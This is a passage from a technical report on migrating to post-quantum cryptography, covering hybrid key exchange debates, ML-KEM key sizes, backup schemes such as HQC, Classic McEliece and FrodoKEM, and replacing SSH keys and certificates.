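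The other response is to combine two post-quantum schemes. CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes "based on different mathematical foundations". That includes pairing a lattice scheme with an elliptic-curve scheme, but also pairing it with, for example, a scheme based on error-correcting codes. Only the second kind of hybrid helps if a quantum computer can break ML-KEM, because the traffic in the table's last row would stay secret if the code-based scheme remained secure. Adding an elliptic-curve scheme as a third component would also keep the protection against early failures.

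Stebila and colleagues allow for hybrids of two or more schemes, but an ordinary browser and server can use a combination only if both recognise its number. RFC 10024 assigns numbers only to pairs of ML-KEM and a curve. Some keys are also too large for TLS 1.3, which limits each public key in the opening message to 65,535 bytes. The smallest key of Classic McEliece, the oldest code-based scheme, is 261,120 bytes. Anyone choosing a backup scheme therefore has to consider the protocol that will carry it.

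The clinic can add key exchanges more easily to its tunnel than to its website. Many site-to-site tunnels use IPsec, a protocol that can run an older key exchange first and then up to seven more, mixing each result into the final key. The later messages can be sent in fragments, so large keys cause fewer problems. The clinic could start with an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, then add a code-based scheme when its firewall vendor supports one. It would have to check that both firewalls require the additional exchange, since some products treat it as optional and continue without it if the other side doesn't respond.

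### The dispute over hybrids

NSA long preferred ML-KEM without a second scheme. According to the *CNSA2 TLS Profile* (2024), ML-KEM-1024 is the only key establishment algorithm on NSA's list for national security systems. In April 2024 guidance, NSA (2024) required systems still using its older list, which includes P-384, to move to the new one. It said it was confident in the new algorithms and pointed out that a badly designed extra layer can damage security. NSA didn't want hybrids added for security, but it always accepted that some protocols or products might require them. A newsletter by six3ro, *Quantum Shadows and Cryptographic Fault Lines*, therefore goes a little too far in describing NSA's position as an explicit rejection of hybrids.

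The German and French agencies, BSI and ANSSI, by contrast, favor hybrids. BSI recommends combining post-quantum key exchange with an older scheme where possible. Under ANSSI's plan for the products it certifies, hybrids are the normal choice, and the agency expects to accept most post-quantum schemes on their own only after about 2030. Both agencies reason that mathematicians have studied the new schemes for less time and that programmers have less experience with them.

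Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed Curve25519, has been the most persistent advocate of hybrids. He opposed a proposal to let TLS use ML-KEM alone, and argues that dropping the curve saves almost nothing while removing a protection that the SIKE experiment showed to be useful. He also distrusts NSA's motives because of its history of influencing standards. NSA had promoted Dual EC, a random number generator that probably contained a back door, and leaked documents led NIST to withdraw its support for it in 2013. There is no public evidence that NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM, and NSA requires ML-KEM for America's own secrets, which makes a deliberate weakness less plausible.

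NSA changed its guidance on 2 December. Valsorda quotes this sentence from the new advisory: "If needing a hybrid key exchange, configure according to IETF RFC 10024". He thinks it makes a harmless explanation of the earlier policy more credible, that NSA wanted fewer options to support. NSA now permits hybrids without recommending them, and it cites the whole RFC rather than one of the three combinations in it. Only SecP384r1MLKEM1024 has both parts on NSA's approved lists, so it is the natural choice for an operator that still has to satisfy CNSA 2.0.

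The main technical objection to hybrids is that two schemes need more code, more testing and more rules about what to do when one of them fails. This objection is weak for TLS, since nearly every server has to keep X25519 or P-256 for older clients anyway, and the additional code does little more than join two strings. It is stronger for a smart card or a sensor with very little memory, where a second scheme may take space that the device needs for updates.

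Critics also point out that a hybrid leads to a second migration, because someone will eventually have to remove the curve. Stebila and colleagues accept this, writing that "ideally, one would not use hybrid key exchange" and describing it as a possible step towards using newer algorithms alone. On a web server, the second migration may only require deleting a name from a list of permitted exchanges, but it is far harder in hardware that can't be updated.

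Rules about elliptic curves could force the second migration earlier. In a mailing-list discussion, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Bernstein asked NIST whether its dates for phasing out elliptic curves also applied to hybrids that contain one. Another participant, from outside NIST, replied that he read the rules as allowing hybrids after 2035 but counting only the strength of their post-quantum half. An organisation bound by the rules should check this interpretation against the final transition plan, which Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published as *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* in October. NIST has no objection to hybrids in principle, since its recommendations on using schemes such as ML-KEM include guidelines for them.

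The events of late 2026 narrowed the practical difference between the two camps. Doubt about the 256-bit curves makes the older half of the hybrid less valuable, and the curve doesn't help against the quantum attack on structured lattices. But keeping X25519 adds only 64 bytes to a connection that already carries more than 2,000 for ML-KEM, and it still protects against bugs in new ML-KEM software. For web connections, the hybrid is also the post-quantum option that other people's software supports, which is reason enough for most organisations to use it.

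### Deployments and adoption

Chrome and Edge have supported post-quantum key exchange since version 131 and Firefox since version 132, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Amazon's delivery network, CloudFront, supports X25519MLKEM768, and since 2022 Cloudflare has used a hybrid, at first with Kyber, for all the websites it serves. Hybrids are also common outside the web. OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to servers, has used one by default since 2022, and the messaging app Signal added one in 2023. Cloudflare also offers ML-KEM in its IPsec service, which connects company sites as the clinic's tunnel does.

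Cloudflare handles enough of the web's traffic to measure how far browsers have moved to post-quantum encryption. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reported in late October that more than half of the traffic from human visitors used it. Cloudflare (2026) put the share at over 65% in April 2026, and Cloudflare had measured 73% by 1 December. The share rose by about 15 percentage points in the first five months and by about 8 points in the next eight months. The slowdown is unsurprising if automatic updates have already reached most browsers and the rest run on old phones or in offices that delay updates.

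Cloudflare supports the hybrid on essentially every site it serves, so its 73% figure mostly reflects support in visitors' software. For support among websites, Latacora cites a Quantum Aether scan of the 10,000 most popular sites, in which about six in ten of those that responded negotiated X25519MLKEM768. The proportion is probably lower among small organisations that run their own servers, because the most popular sites tend to have large technical staffs or modern hosting.

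Neither figure covers signatures or a company's internal connections. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade* (2026) points out that the 73% of connections still rely on older certificates to prove the website's identity. Cloudflare itself still has work to do here, and on 3 December it moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026).

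### Turning it on and checking it

A server that the organisation runs itself needs TLS 1.3 and a cryptographic library that supports ML-KEM, such as OpenSSL 3.5 or later. The administrator puts X25519MLKEM768 first in the server's list of permitted key exchanges and restarts the service. On a managed service, the administrator may need to choose a TLS policy that makes the same change, or the provider may have made it already.

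An inventory should record what a connection actually negotiates, because a server can support the hybrid and still choose X25519 if its own list puts X25519 first. Cloudflare Radar has a public test that connects to any host and reports the result. It uses the standard web port, 443, unless the user enters another, which makes it useful for services that an ordinary browser test would miss. For an internal server, an administrator with a recent version of OpenSSL can run this command, with the server's own name in place of the example:

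`openssl s_client -connect portal.example:443 -tls1_3 -groups X25519MLKEM768`

The command offers only the hybrid exchange, so if the connection succeeds, the server supports it. OpenSSL also prints the name of the negotiated exchange. Repeating the test with `X25519` at the end shows whether the server still accepts the old exchange on its own. In packet captures, X25519MLKEM768 appears as 4588, or 11EC in hexadecimal.

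A server that was upgraded early may no longer provide post-quantum key exchange. Before NIST finished ML-KEM, browsers and servers used a hybrid, numbered 25497, with a draft version of Kyber. Kwiatkowski and colleagues marked that hybrid as obsolete, and current browsers no longer offer it. A server upgraded in early 2024 and not since may support only the draft. If so, its configuration looks post-quantum, but connections from current browsers use X25519 alone.

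If only one side supports the hybrid, the connection falls back by design to an older exchange that both support, and the visitor sees the same padlock. Browsers usually include a separate X25519 key in the opening message so that the fallback needs no extra round trip. An attacker in the middle can't delete the hybrid from the browser's list undetected, because the server signs a record of the messages it received and the browser would detect the change. This protection fails if the attacker can forge the server's signature during the connection.

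A public website normally has to keep the fallback for old devices. Its administrator can log the key exchange negotiated for each connection to see which clients still need the fallback. *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes how customers can do this in Cloudflare's analytics and logs. If most of the connections still using the fallback come from one outdated app, updating the app will help more than any change to the server. Where an organisation controls both ends, it should remove the fallback after testing, so that a misconfiguration causes a visible failure instead of a silent return to X25519.

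Cloudflare Research's *Post-Quantum Key Agreement* lists the hybrid as available with TLS 1.3, including HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. TLS 1.2 has no standard hybrid. A server that permits both TLS versions will use the hybrid with modern browsers and an older exchange with any client limited to TLS 1.2, so a successful test from a new laptop doesn't show that other clients are using the hybrid.

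The connection between a content delivery network and the origin server needs its own test. According to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*, Cloudflare now probes customers' origin servers that support TLS 1.3 to learn which key exchanges they accept, and it prefers a post-quantum one wherever it can. That connection can be post-quantum only if the origin's owner has enabled hybrid key exchange, which the clinic's web contractor has not yet done.

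The contractor would first enable TLS 1.3 and X25519MLKEM768 on the origin, and the IT manager would then test the origin directly with the OpenSSL command. Once the server's log shows the delivery network connecting with the new exchange, the contractor can refuse TLS 1.2 and X25519 without ML-KEM, and block connections that don't come from the delivery network. The same check is needed for any device that decrypts traffic and encrypts it again, such as a load balancer or a company firewall that inspects web traffic, because each one begins a new connection with its own key exchange.

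## Choosing key sizes and backup algorithms

Anyone who enables ML-KEM must choose one of its three sizes. After the lattice papers, CIRG advised adopters to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also strongly recommended that NIST and other bodies standardise more public-key schemes "based on diverse designs", even if they are somewhat less efficient. Organisations can act on the first recommendation this month, but the second depends on standards bodies, and NIST's only planned backup for key exchange still has no finished standard.

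### The three sizes of ML-KEM

NIST sorts post-quantum schemes into categories by comparing them with AES. Breaking a category 1 scheme should take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility. For categories 3 and 5, the comparison is with 192-bit and 256-bit keys. The key and ciphertext sizes below come from the security company Project Eleven's register of post-quantum algorithms, and the estimates in the last column come from Kyber's designers.

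| | Rank k | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) | Claimed category | Estimated operations to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 800 | 768 | 1 | 2¹⁵¹ |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 1,184 | 1,088 | 3 | 2²¹⁵ |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 5 | 2²⁸⁷ |

The estimates are for ordinary computers and have a wide margin of error. In the same units, NIST estimates that finding an AES key takes 2¹⁴³, 2²⁰⁷ and 2²⁷² operations for the three key sizes, so each size of ML-KEM modestly exceeds the threshold for its security category.

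A higher security level protects against gradual improvements in known attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that an improvement cut the exponent in each attack's operation count by a third. Breaking ML-KEM-512 would then take about 2¹⁰¹ operations, which a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would finish in about 80,000 years. That margin is too small, because an attacker could use many machines and improve the method further. ML-KEM-768 would drop to 2¹⁴³, about as strong as AES-128 is today, and ML-KEM-1024 would still be at 2¹⁹¹.

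A higher level uses a higher rank, which slows the quantum attack that Anthropic published, but it may slow a different attack on the structure that all three sizes share much less, or not at all. For example, the 2022 attack on SIKE took about an hour on the smallest version and under 21 hours on the largest, so users who had chosen the highest level gained less than a day.

Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds a safety margin against better versions of known attacks, with little overhead. To guard against a flaw in the lattice structure that both share, an organisation needs a scheme based on different mathematics.

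### When to use ML-KEM-1024

NSA requires ML-KEM-1024 because CNSA 2.0 aims for the 256-bit security level everywhere, as Valsorda explains, so the requirement isn't evidence that NSA has found a problem with the smaller sizes. NIST recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default in its ML-KEM standard because it offers a large security margin with reasonable performance, and browsers use it too. CIRG recommends the top level only where the application can handle it.

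Most computers can handle ML-KEM-1024. It takes perhaps 40% more processor time than ML-KEM-768, but both finish in hundredths of a millisecond. The larger key usually doesn't cause a new packet problem either, because a browser's opening message already needs two packets with ML-KEM-768, and the extra 384 bytes normally fit into the second one.

The larger size is harder to use on very small devices and very slow links. PQShield (2026), which sells post-quantum software and chip designs, evaluated ML-KEM for Japan's cryptography programme, CRYPTREC, before the lattice papers appeared. It judged the security margins of all three sizes adequate but warned that the keys and ciphertexts could be a problem for devices with little memory. A private key for ML-KEM-1024 takes 3,168 bytes, compared with 2,400 for ML-KEM-768, and a smart card may have only a few thousand bytes of working memory in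 total.

Large keys are a bigger problem on slow radio links. A sensor on LoRaWAN, a long-range radio network for small devices, can send only 51 bytes per packet at the slowest European setting. It would need 16 packets to send an ML-KEM-512 public key, 24 for ML-KEM-768 and 31 for ML-KEM-1024. ML-KEM-512 is a sensible choice for a battery-powered sensor that reports soil moisture.

Compatibility is the more common obstacle. A public website has to use ML-KEM-768 because that is the size browsers offer. The clinic could choose ML-KEM-1024 for its tunnel, but it has to check which sizes the delivery network accepts for the link to its origin server.

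CIRG addressed its advice to organisations that are adopting the standards, and it fits new deployments best. Ryan warned about hurried changes, so a deployment that already runs ML-KEM-768 can wait until its next planned upgrade to move to the larger size.

### Backups built on error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so the receiver can repair damage. The simplest one sends every bit three times. If 000 arrives as 010, the receiver takes a majority vote and reads 0. Better codes repair far more damage with less repetition, but only if the receiver knows an efficient way to decode them. For a code with no visible pattern, finding the errors is extremely hard once there are thousands of bits.

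Code-based schemes rely on a problem that resembles the noisy equations behind ML-KEM, but the noise is different. In a lattice scheme, nearly every answer is wrong by a small amount, whereas the answers in a code-based scheme are single bits, most of them correct, and the attacker doesn't know which are wrong.

HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) uses this noise much as ML-KEM uses its own. The steps below work on long rows of bits. Multiplication follows a shift rule similar to ML-KEM's, but without the flipped signs. A row is "sparse" if almost all its bits are 0.

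1. The owner picks two sparse secret rows, x and y, and a random row, h. The public key consists of h and s = x + h·y.
2. The sender uses an error-correcting code to stretch the message into a long row, c, and picks three more sparse rows, r₁, r₂ and e.
3. The sender transmits u = r₁ + h·r₂ and v = c + s·r₂ + e.
4. The owner computes v − u·y. The terms that contain h cancel, which leaves c + x·r₂ − r₁·y + e.
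5. Everything after c in that result comes from sparse rows, so it damages few enough bits for the code to repair, and the owner recovers the message.

An eavesdropper who doesn't know y can't cancel the terms with h, and without that step the damage is far too great to repair.

Very occasionally, even the key's owner cannot correct the errors in a ciphertext, and decryption fails. An attacker who can provoke such failures may learn something about the secret key, so their frequency matters. NIST chose HQC over a rival called BIKE because of this risk. *Status Report on the Fourth Round* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains that BIKE has smaller keys, and ciphertexts about a third the size of HQC's. But researchers were still finding attacks on BIKE in the final round because earlier estimates of its failure rate were wrong, while the estimates for HQC had stayed stable.

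HQC-192, the category 3 version, has a public key of 4,522 bytes and a ciphertext of 9,042 bytes, together about six times the size of ML-KEM-768's. The benchmarks that Alagic and colleagues cite total about 1.45 million processor cycles for a complete exchange, or half a millisecond at 3 GHz. The sizes may still change. For the smallest version of HQC, Project Eleven lists a ciphertext of 4,433 bytes, 64 fewer than NIST listed in 2025.

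HQC's standard is running late. When NIST chose HQC in March 2025, it planned to publish the final standard in about two years. It expected to release a draft for comment within about a year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). Robinson's *FIPS 207* (2025) presented HQC at a NIST conference that September under the number planned for its standard, but NIST's transition report of October 2026 still listed the standard as under development. A final version by March 2027 now looks unlikely.

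People can already experiment with HQC in cryptographic libraries such as Bouncy Castle, and the VPN provider Mullvad has used it alongside ML-KEM in its app and servers. Anyone who deploys it now must be able to update both ends when the final standard comes out, since the current version may not work with the final one. Operators of US national security systems shouldn't plan around HQC yet. NSA wrote in December 2024 that it did not intend to add future NIST post-quantum standards to its list, though Bureaucracy Times notes that this was before NIST picked HQC.

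Classic McEliece is a much older design, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. The key's owner starts with an error-correcting code that has a fast decoder and publishes a disguised description of it, which looks like a random table of bits. In the smallest version, that table has 768 rows of 2,720 bits, or 261,120 bytes. The sender picks 64 of 3,488 positions at random and uses the table to compute a ciphertext of 768 bits, or 96 bytes, from them. Only the owner, who knows the original code, can recover the 64 positions from the ciphertext, and both sides derive their shared key from those positions.

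The best attacks known against Classic McEliece go back to 1962 and don't use the hidden code. Alagic and colleagues write that most of the practical progress on these attacks is more than 30 years old, and that quantum computers speed them up about as much as they speed up guessing. This long record is the main argument for Classic McEliece, but the scheme has also had a theoretical setback. Researchers have proposed a method that would be faster at distinguishing its disguised codes from random ones, at sizes well beyond those in use. Like Anthropic's result, it is asymptotic, and distinguishing a code from a random one is not the same as decrypting a message.

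A category 3 public key for Classic McEliece is 524,160 bytes, too large for TLS 1.3 and for an ordinary key-exchange message in IPsec. The scheme suits systems that send a public key once and use it many times, such as file encryption and some VPNs. Rosenpass, an add-on for the WireGuard VPN, uses Classic McEliece for the long-lived keys that identify each computer and a lattice scheme for fresh keys. Without the fresh keys, anyone who stole a long-lived private key could decrypt every recorded message encrypted to it.

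Generating a key is also slow. The cited benchmarks give about 430 million cycles, or 0.14 seconds, for the category 3 version, while encrypting and decrypting take well under a tenth of a millisecond each. Bernstein, who helped design Classic McEliece, disputes NIST's speed figures. In August 2025, NIST rejected his formal request for a correction, and he appealed. According to a post in the mailing-list thread *Classic McEliece*, the figures are "wildly inaccurate" and come from a pre-release version of a software library. Faster key generation would make the scheme more attractive for VPNs.

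In March 2025, NIST decided not to standardise Classic McEliece. Few organisations had expressed interest, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was already considering it, so a separate NIST standard might have been incompatible with ISO's. NIST may still adopt ISO's version.

### FrodoKEM and unstructured lattices

FrodoKEM uses noisy equations like ML-KEM's, but without the shift-and-flip rule. The category 3 version, FrodoKEM-976, uses a 976-by-976 table of 952,576 numbers. As with ML-KEM, the two computers expand the table from a seed, but they have to compute every number separately.

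FrodoKEM-976 has large keys because its lattice is unstructured, so combining one row with one column gives only one number. In ML-KEM, the lattice's structure lets one multiplication of two blocks produce 256 useful numbers, enough to carry a 256-bit secret. To get enough numbers, FrodoKEM-976 uses eight secret columns on one side and eight rows on the other, which gives 64 numbers that carry three bits each. The owner has to publish noisy answers for all eight columns, a total of 7,808 numbers of 16 bits. With the seed, the public key is 15,632 bytes. The ciphertext is 15,792 bytes.

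Each FrodoKEM operation takes roughly a millisecond on a processor with built-in support for AES, which the algorithm can use to expand the table. This is dozens of times slower than ML-KEM but hardly noticeable in a connection that lasts minutes. The delay could be much longer on a small chip without that support.

In 2020 NIST kept FrodoKEM in its competition as a conservative backup in case somebody found new attacks on structured lattices, but it dropped FrodoKEM in 2022, mainly because of its performance. ISO later included FrodoKEM in the same draft amendment as ML-KEM and Classic McEliece. Buyers who need a published standard should check which version of the amendment a product follows. Germany's BSI recommends both FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, and libraries such as Botan, Bouncy Castle and liboqs include them. RFC 10024 covers neither, so in practice they work only between computers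 whose owners have agreed to use them.

| Category 3 version | Mathematical basis | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattice | 1,184 | 1,088 | NIST standard since August 2024 |
| HQC-192 | Structured code | 4,522 | 9,042 | NIST standard under development |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Unstructured lattice | 15,632 | 15,792 | Dropped by NIST in 2022, taken up by ISO |
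| Classic McEliece 460896 | Disguised code | 524,160 | 156 | Not selected by NIST in 2025, taken up by ISO |

### Which backup covers which failure

The three alternatives, FrodoKEM, HQC and Classic McEliece, do not use the structured lattices that Anthropic's quantum attack exploits. The lattice papers increase confidence in FrodoKEM because the supporting theorems and Anthropic's unsuccessful search for an attack both concern unstructured lattices. The papers contain no evidence about codes, so they do not change confidence in HQC or Classic McEliece.

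FrodoKEM is not necessarily the best partner for ML-KEM. The table shows, for each kind of attack, which schemes would probably survive if someone found a practical version.

| Practical attack on | ML-KEM | FrodoKEM | HQC | Classic McEliece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The structure of module lattices | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lattices in general | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The shift rule in HQC's codes | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
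| The disguise in Classic McEliece | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Random codes in general | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |

For someone worried only about the weakness suggested by Anthropic's papers, FrodoKEM has the best evidence behind it. HQC protects against a wider range of lattice attacks, but it has a regular structure of its own. Its designers chose row lengths that leave attackers as little algebraic structure as possible to exploit, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. HQC and ML-KEM also follow such similar steps that one new idea might conceivably damage both. Classic McEliece differs most from ML-KEM and has the longest record, but its keys are enormous.

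### Ten million connections a day

The table compares the overhead of adding each post-quantum scheme to a hypothetical web service that already uses X25519 and accepts ten million new connections a day. The last column is based on an assumed average of one megabyte of pages and pictures per connection.

| Added scheme | Extra bytes per connection | Extra data per day | Increase in total traffic |
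|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | 2,272 | 22.7 GB | 0.2% |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 3,136 | 31.4 GB | 0.3% |
| HQC-192 | 13,564 | 135.6 GB | 1.4% |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 31,424 | 314.2 GB | 3.1% |
| FrodoKEM-1344 (category 5) | 43,216 | 432.2 GB | 4.3% |

Going from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds less than 9 gigabytes a day, which is negligible for a service of this size. Even FrodoKEM-976 is affordable. About half of its data goes from the server to visitors, which costs about $8 a day at an assumed five cents per outgoing gigabyte. The server's share of the computation takes one processor core around three hours a day.

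For a website, the delay would be more noticeable than the added cost. A computer opening a connection usually sends about ten packets, or 14,000 bytes, and then waits for confirmation that they arrived. Neither a FrodoKEM-976 public key nor the server's reply fits into that first batch, so the handshake can need two extra round trips. On a mobile connection with a round trip of 80 milliseconds, that adds 160 milliseconds before the page starts to load. HQC-192 avoids this with today's certificates, though larger post-quantum certificates could push the server's reply over the limit.

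If the clinic's firewalls agree on a new key every hour, FrodoKEM-976 adds about three-quarters of a megabyte a day to the tunnel's traffic, less than a single X-ray image. CIRG's phrase "some cost in efficiency" therefore covers very different amounts of overhead. A large website would have to send FrodoKEM's extra data on every visit, but a link between two offices could run FrodoKEM and ML-KEM together without anybody noticing.

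### The call for more standards

NIST already accepts the argument for diversity. Alagic and colleagues write that NIST wants to reduce the risk that one breakthrough "will leave no viable standard for key establishment". NIST and CIRG differ on how many alternatives are enough. Each additional standard complicates protocols and migrations, which Alagic and colleagues give as one reason for leaving out Classic McEliece. Every scheme also needs its own tested software, and cryptographers have to divide their attention among more schemes.

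NIST responded to the lattice papers on 3 December by reaffirming its confidence in its existing standards. Its transition report, approved six weeks earlier, included no plans for any key-exchange backup besides HQC, according to Bureaucracy Times. If HQC failed, NIST would have no replacement for ML-KEM in preparation. Such a failure is plausible because SIKE, one of the four candidates NIST took into its last round in July 2022, was broken within weeks.

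The lattice papers strengthen the case for FrodoKEM in particular. NIST dropped it because structured lattices were much more efficient and seemed about as safe. The efficiency gap is the same as in 2022, but there is now published evidence that the structure can help a quantum attacker, at least in theory. FrodoKEM also needs less work than a new design, because ISO and several library developers have already written specifications and code.

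More standards won't help anyone who has to migrate in the next year or two. NIST took almost seven years to go from the first submissions, in November 2017, to finished standards. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told organisations to keep migrating to the 2024 standards while NIST prepares HQC, according to SecurityWeek.

Anyone buying equipment that has to last fifteen years should ask for enough memory to hold the ciphertexts of HQC-192 (9,042 bytes) and FrodoKEM (15,792 bytes). A device with just enough memory for ML-KEM-1024's 1,568-byte ciphertext cannot hold either.

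## Replacing signatures, certificates and firmware keys

Most migration plans leave signatures until after key exchange, because a forger cannot interfere with a connection that has already ended. The anonymous *SSH Modernization Guide* says signatures can wait because their algorithms matter only while their keys are in use.

Someone who can forge a company's signature in 2036 can write a contract, date it 2026 and sign it with the key the company used that year. Anyone who relies on old signatures therefore needs proof that they were made before the algorithm failed, such as a timestamp with a post-quantum signature.

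The suspected weakness in the 256-bit curves changed that advice because it might let an ordinary computer forge signatures before Q-Day. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, described a significant advance in attacks by ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system.

### Why adding a new key is only half the work

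A hybrid key exchange protects a connection as soon as both ends use it, but a new signing key adds no protection until systems stop accepting the old one, because an attacker can choose which key's signatures to forge. If a server accepts logins from both an old Ed25519 key and a new ML-DSA key, somebody who can forge Ed25519 signatures can still log in. Valsorda's rule is that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable anchors (keys that a device trusts without further proof) remain.

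Replacing a signature algorithm takes the same four stages everywhere:

1. Update every device that checks signatures so that it understands the new algorithm.
2. Give those devices the new public key.
3. Start signing with the new private key.
4. Make the devices reject the old key.

The risk of forgery doesn't fall until stage four, which is also the stage most likely to cause an outage, because anything the team overlooked stops working. An administrator can reach stage four on one SSH server in an afternoon, but a chip with a fixed key may never reach it.

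### How large the new signatures are

ML-DSA comes in three sizes. The digits in each name give the number of rows and columns of blocks in its table of coefficients, so ML-DSA-65 has six rows and five columns. An ordinary computer can create or check a signature in well under a millisecond with any of the three, but their keys and signatures are much larger than those of the older schemes.

When a browser connects to a website, the server usually sends two certificates. One contains the server's public key and a signature from an intermediate authority. The other contains the intermediate's public key and a signature from the root authority, whose key the browser already has. The server also signs the handshake, which makes three signatures and two public keys in total. On the public web, there are usually two more signatures, from public logs where authorities record the certificates they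 issue. The last two columns add these up, assuming everybody uses the same algorithm.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Private network: 3 signatures, 2 keys | Public web: 5 signatures, 2 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 384 |
| P-384 | 96 | 96 | 480 | 672 |
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 | 1,280 | 1,792 |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | 1,920 | 2,688 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 9,884 | 14,724 |
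| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 13,831 | 20,449 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 19,065 | 28,319 |

With ML-DSA-44 on the public web, five signatures and two public keys take 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes, about eight times as much as with RSA-2048. The server's half of X25519MLKEM768 brings the total to 15,844 bytes. A server can send only about 14,000 bytes before it has to wait for confirmation, so the visitor waits for an extra round trip. On a private network, the total is 11,004 bytes, which fits within that limit.

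Cao (2026), in *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte*, measured the delay before the first byte arrives and found that it rises in steps, each time the certificates outgrow what the server can send at once. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping ML-DSA into today's certificates would push handshakes past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections on real networks.

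### SSH logins

SSH is the easiest place to start because one administrator often controls both ends. The server keeps a list of public keys it accepts for login, and the administrator's computer signs a value from the session to prove that it holds a matching private key. The server proves its own identity to the administrator with a separate key, called the host key.

Version 10.6, which OpenSSH (2026) released on 6 October, enables a hybrid key type called ssh-mldsa44-ed25519. Every signature has an ML-DSA-44 part and an Ed25519 part, and the other side accepts it only if both are valid, so a forger has to break both. The clinic's web contractor, who manages the portal's origin server over SSH, could switch as follows:

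1. Update OpenSSH to 10.6 or later on both computers and check the version with `ssh -V`.
2. Create a key with `ssh-keygen -t mldsa44-ed25519`.
3. Add the new public key to the server's list and leave the old one there for now.
4. Log in with only the new key in a second window, keeping the first session open in case something goes wrong.
5. Delete the old key from the server's list and confirm that the server now refuses it.
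6. Replace the host key in the same order, and finish by deleting the old host key from every computer that remembers it.

On a server with many users, the administrator can enforce the change with the `PubkeyAcceptedAlgorithms` setting, which limits the key types the server accepts. OpenSSH first offered the hybrid as an experiment in version 10.4, and anyone who created a key with the experimental version has to make a new one.

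Not every system supports post-quantum SSH keys yet. McDaniel's *A Quick Guide to Upgrading Your GitHub SSH Keys for Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists Fedora 45, Arch Linux and Debian's development version as the systems with OpenSSH 10.6, which the keys require. Ubuntu 26.10 has 10.5, and Microsoft's preview for Windows is based on 10.4. GitHub turned on post-quantum key exchange in October but still lists only RSA, elliptic-curve and Ed25519 keys for logging in. McDaniel advises keeping the old key until GitHub accepts the new type.

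OpenSSH's developers changed the defaults in the week of NSA's advisory. Linuxiac's *OpenSSH Adopts New Cryptographic Defaults* (2026) reports that running `ssh-keygen` without options in the development version now creates a P-384 key instead of an Ed25519 one. This is probably because older servers support P-384 but not the ML-DSA-44 hybrid. An administrator who wants a post-quantum key still has to specify that key type. OpenSSH now gives priority to signatures from the hybrid where both sides support it, according to rueda (2026), in *Cryptography changes in OpenSSH (in OpenBSD -current)*. The developers also added a hybrid of ML-DSA-87 and P-384, which they have not yet enabled. It would suit organisations that want the largest version of ML-DSA and would rather not pair it with a 256-bit curve.

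### Private certificate authorities

Many companies run their own certificate authority to identify laptops, internal servers and remote-access systems. They control the devices that check these certificates, so they can adopt ML-DSA without waiting for the browser makers if their software supports it. Valsorda recommends moving private authorities to ML-DSA and using an older algorithm only where that is impossible.

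The company first creates an ML-DSA root and keeps its private key offline. It then installs the root certificate on every device through the system that already manages them, issues new certificates to servers and laptops, and removes the old root. Chrome's coming ban on P-256 authority keys doesn't cover private authorities, so the company has to set its own date for removing the old root.

Suppose a company has replaced the certificates on 1,950 of its 2,000 laptops. The other 50 are in drawers or with staff abroad, so the remote-access server still trusts the old root to let them connect. An attacker who can forge the old root's signature can make a certificate in the name of any of the 2,000 laptops, including those with new certificates. The server therefore remains as vulnerable to forged certificates as it was before the replacement began.

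The company could send the 50 laptops to a separate server that still trusts the old root but only renews certificates. The main server can then reject the old root at once. The laptops also need to stop trusting the old root, because any that still trust it would accept a fake server. Each laptop that drops it is safe from that attack, so the risk falls with every laptop updated.

### Public web certificates

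A website owner cannot complete stage four alone, because browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and nearly any of them can issue one for any web address. Even if a bank replaced its own certificate, an attacker who could forge another trusted authority's signature could still impersonate the bank. Browser makers therefore have to remove every weak authority key. Google plans to remove P-256 authority keys from Chrome on 15 March 2027.

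Hurst counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's programme. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on one of these authority certificates, and Google Trust Services, which Hurst founded, accounts for nearly two-thirds of that share. He says it chose P-256 because the signatures are small and quick to check, and because everyone expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 together. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, uses P-384 and isn't affected.

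Most website owners should notice nothing. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before the deadline and hosting companies to handle the renewals. Certificate authorities have much less time. They need new P-384 or RSA keys to issue from by 15 December, because a 90-day certificate issued after that date will still be valid in mid-March.

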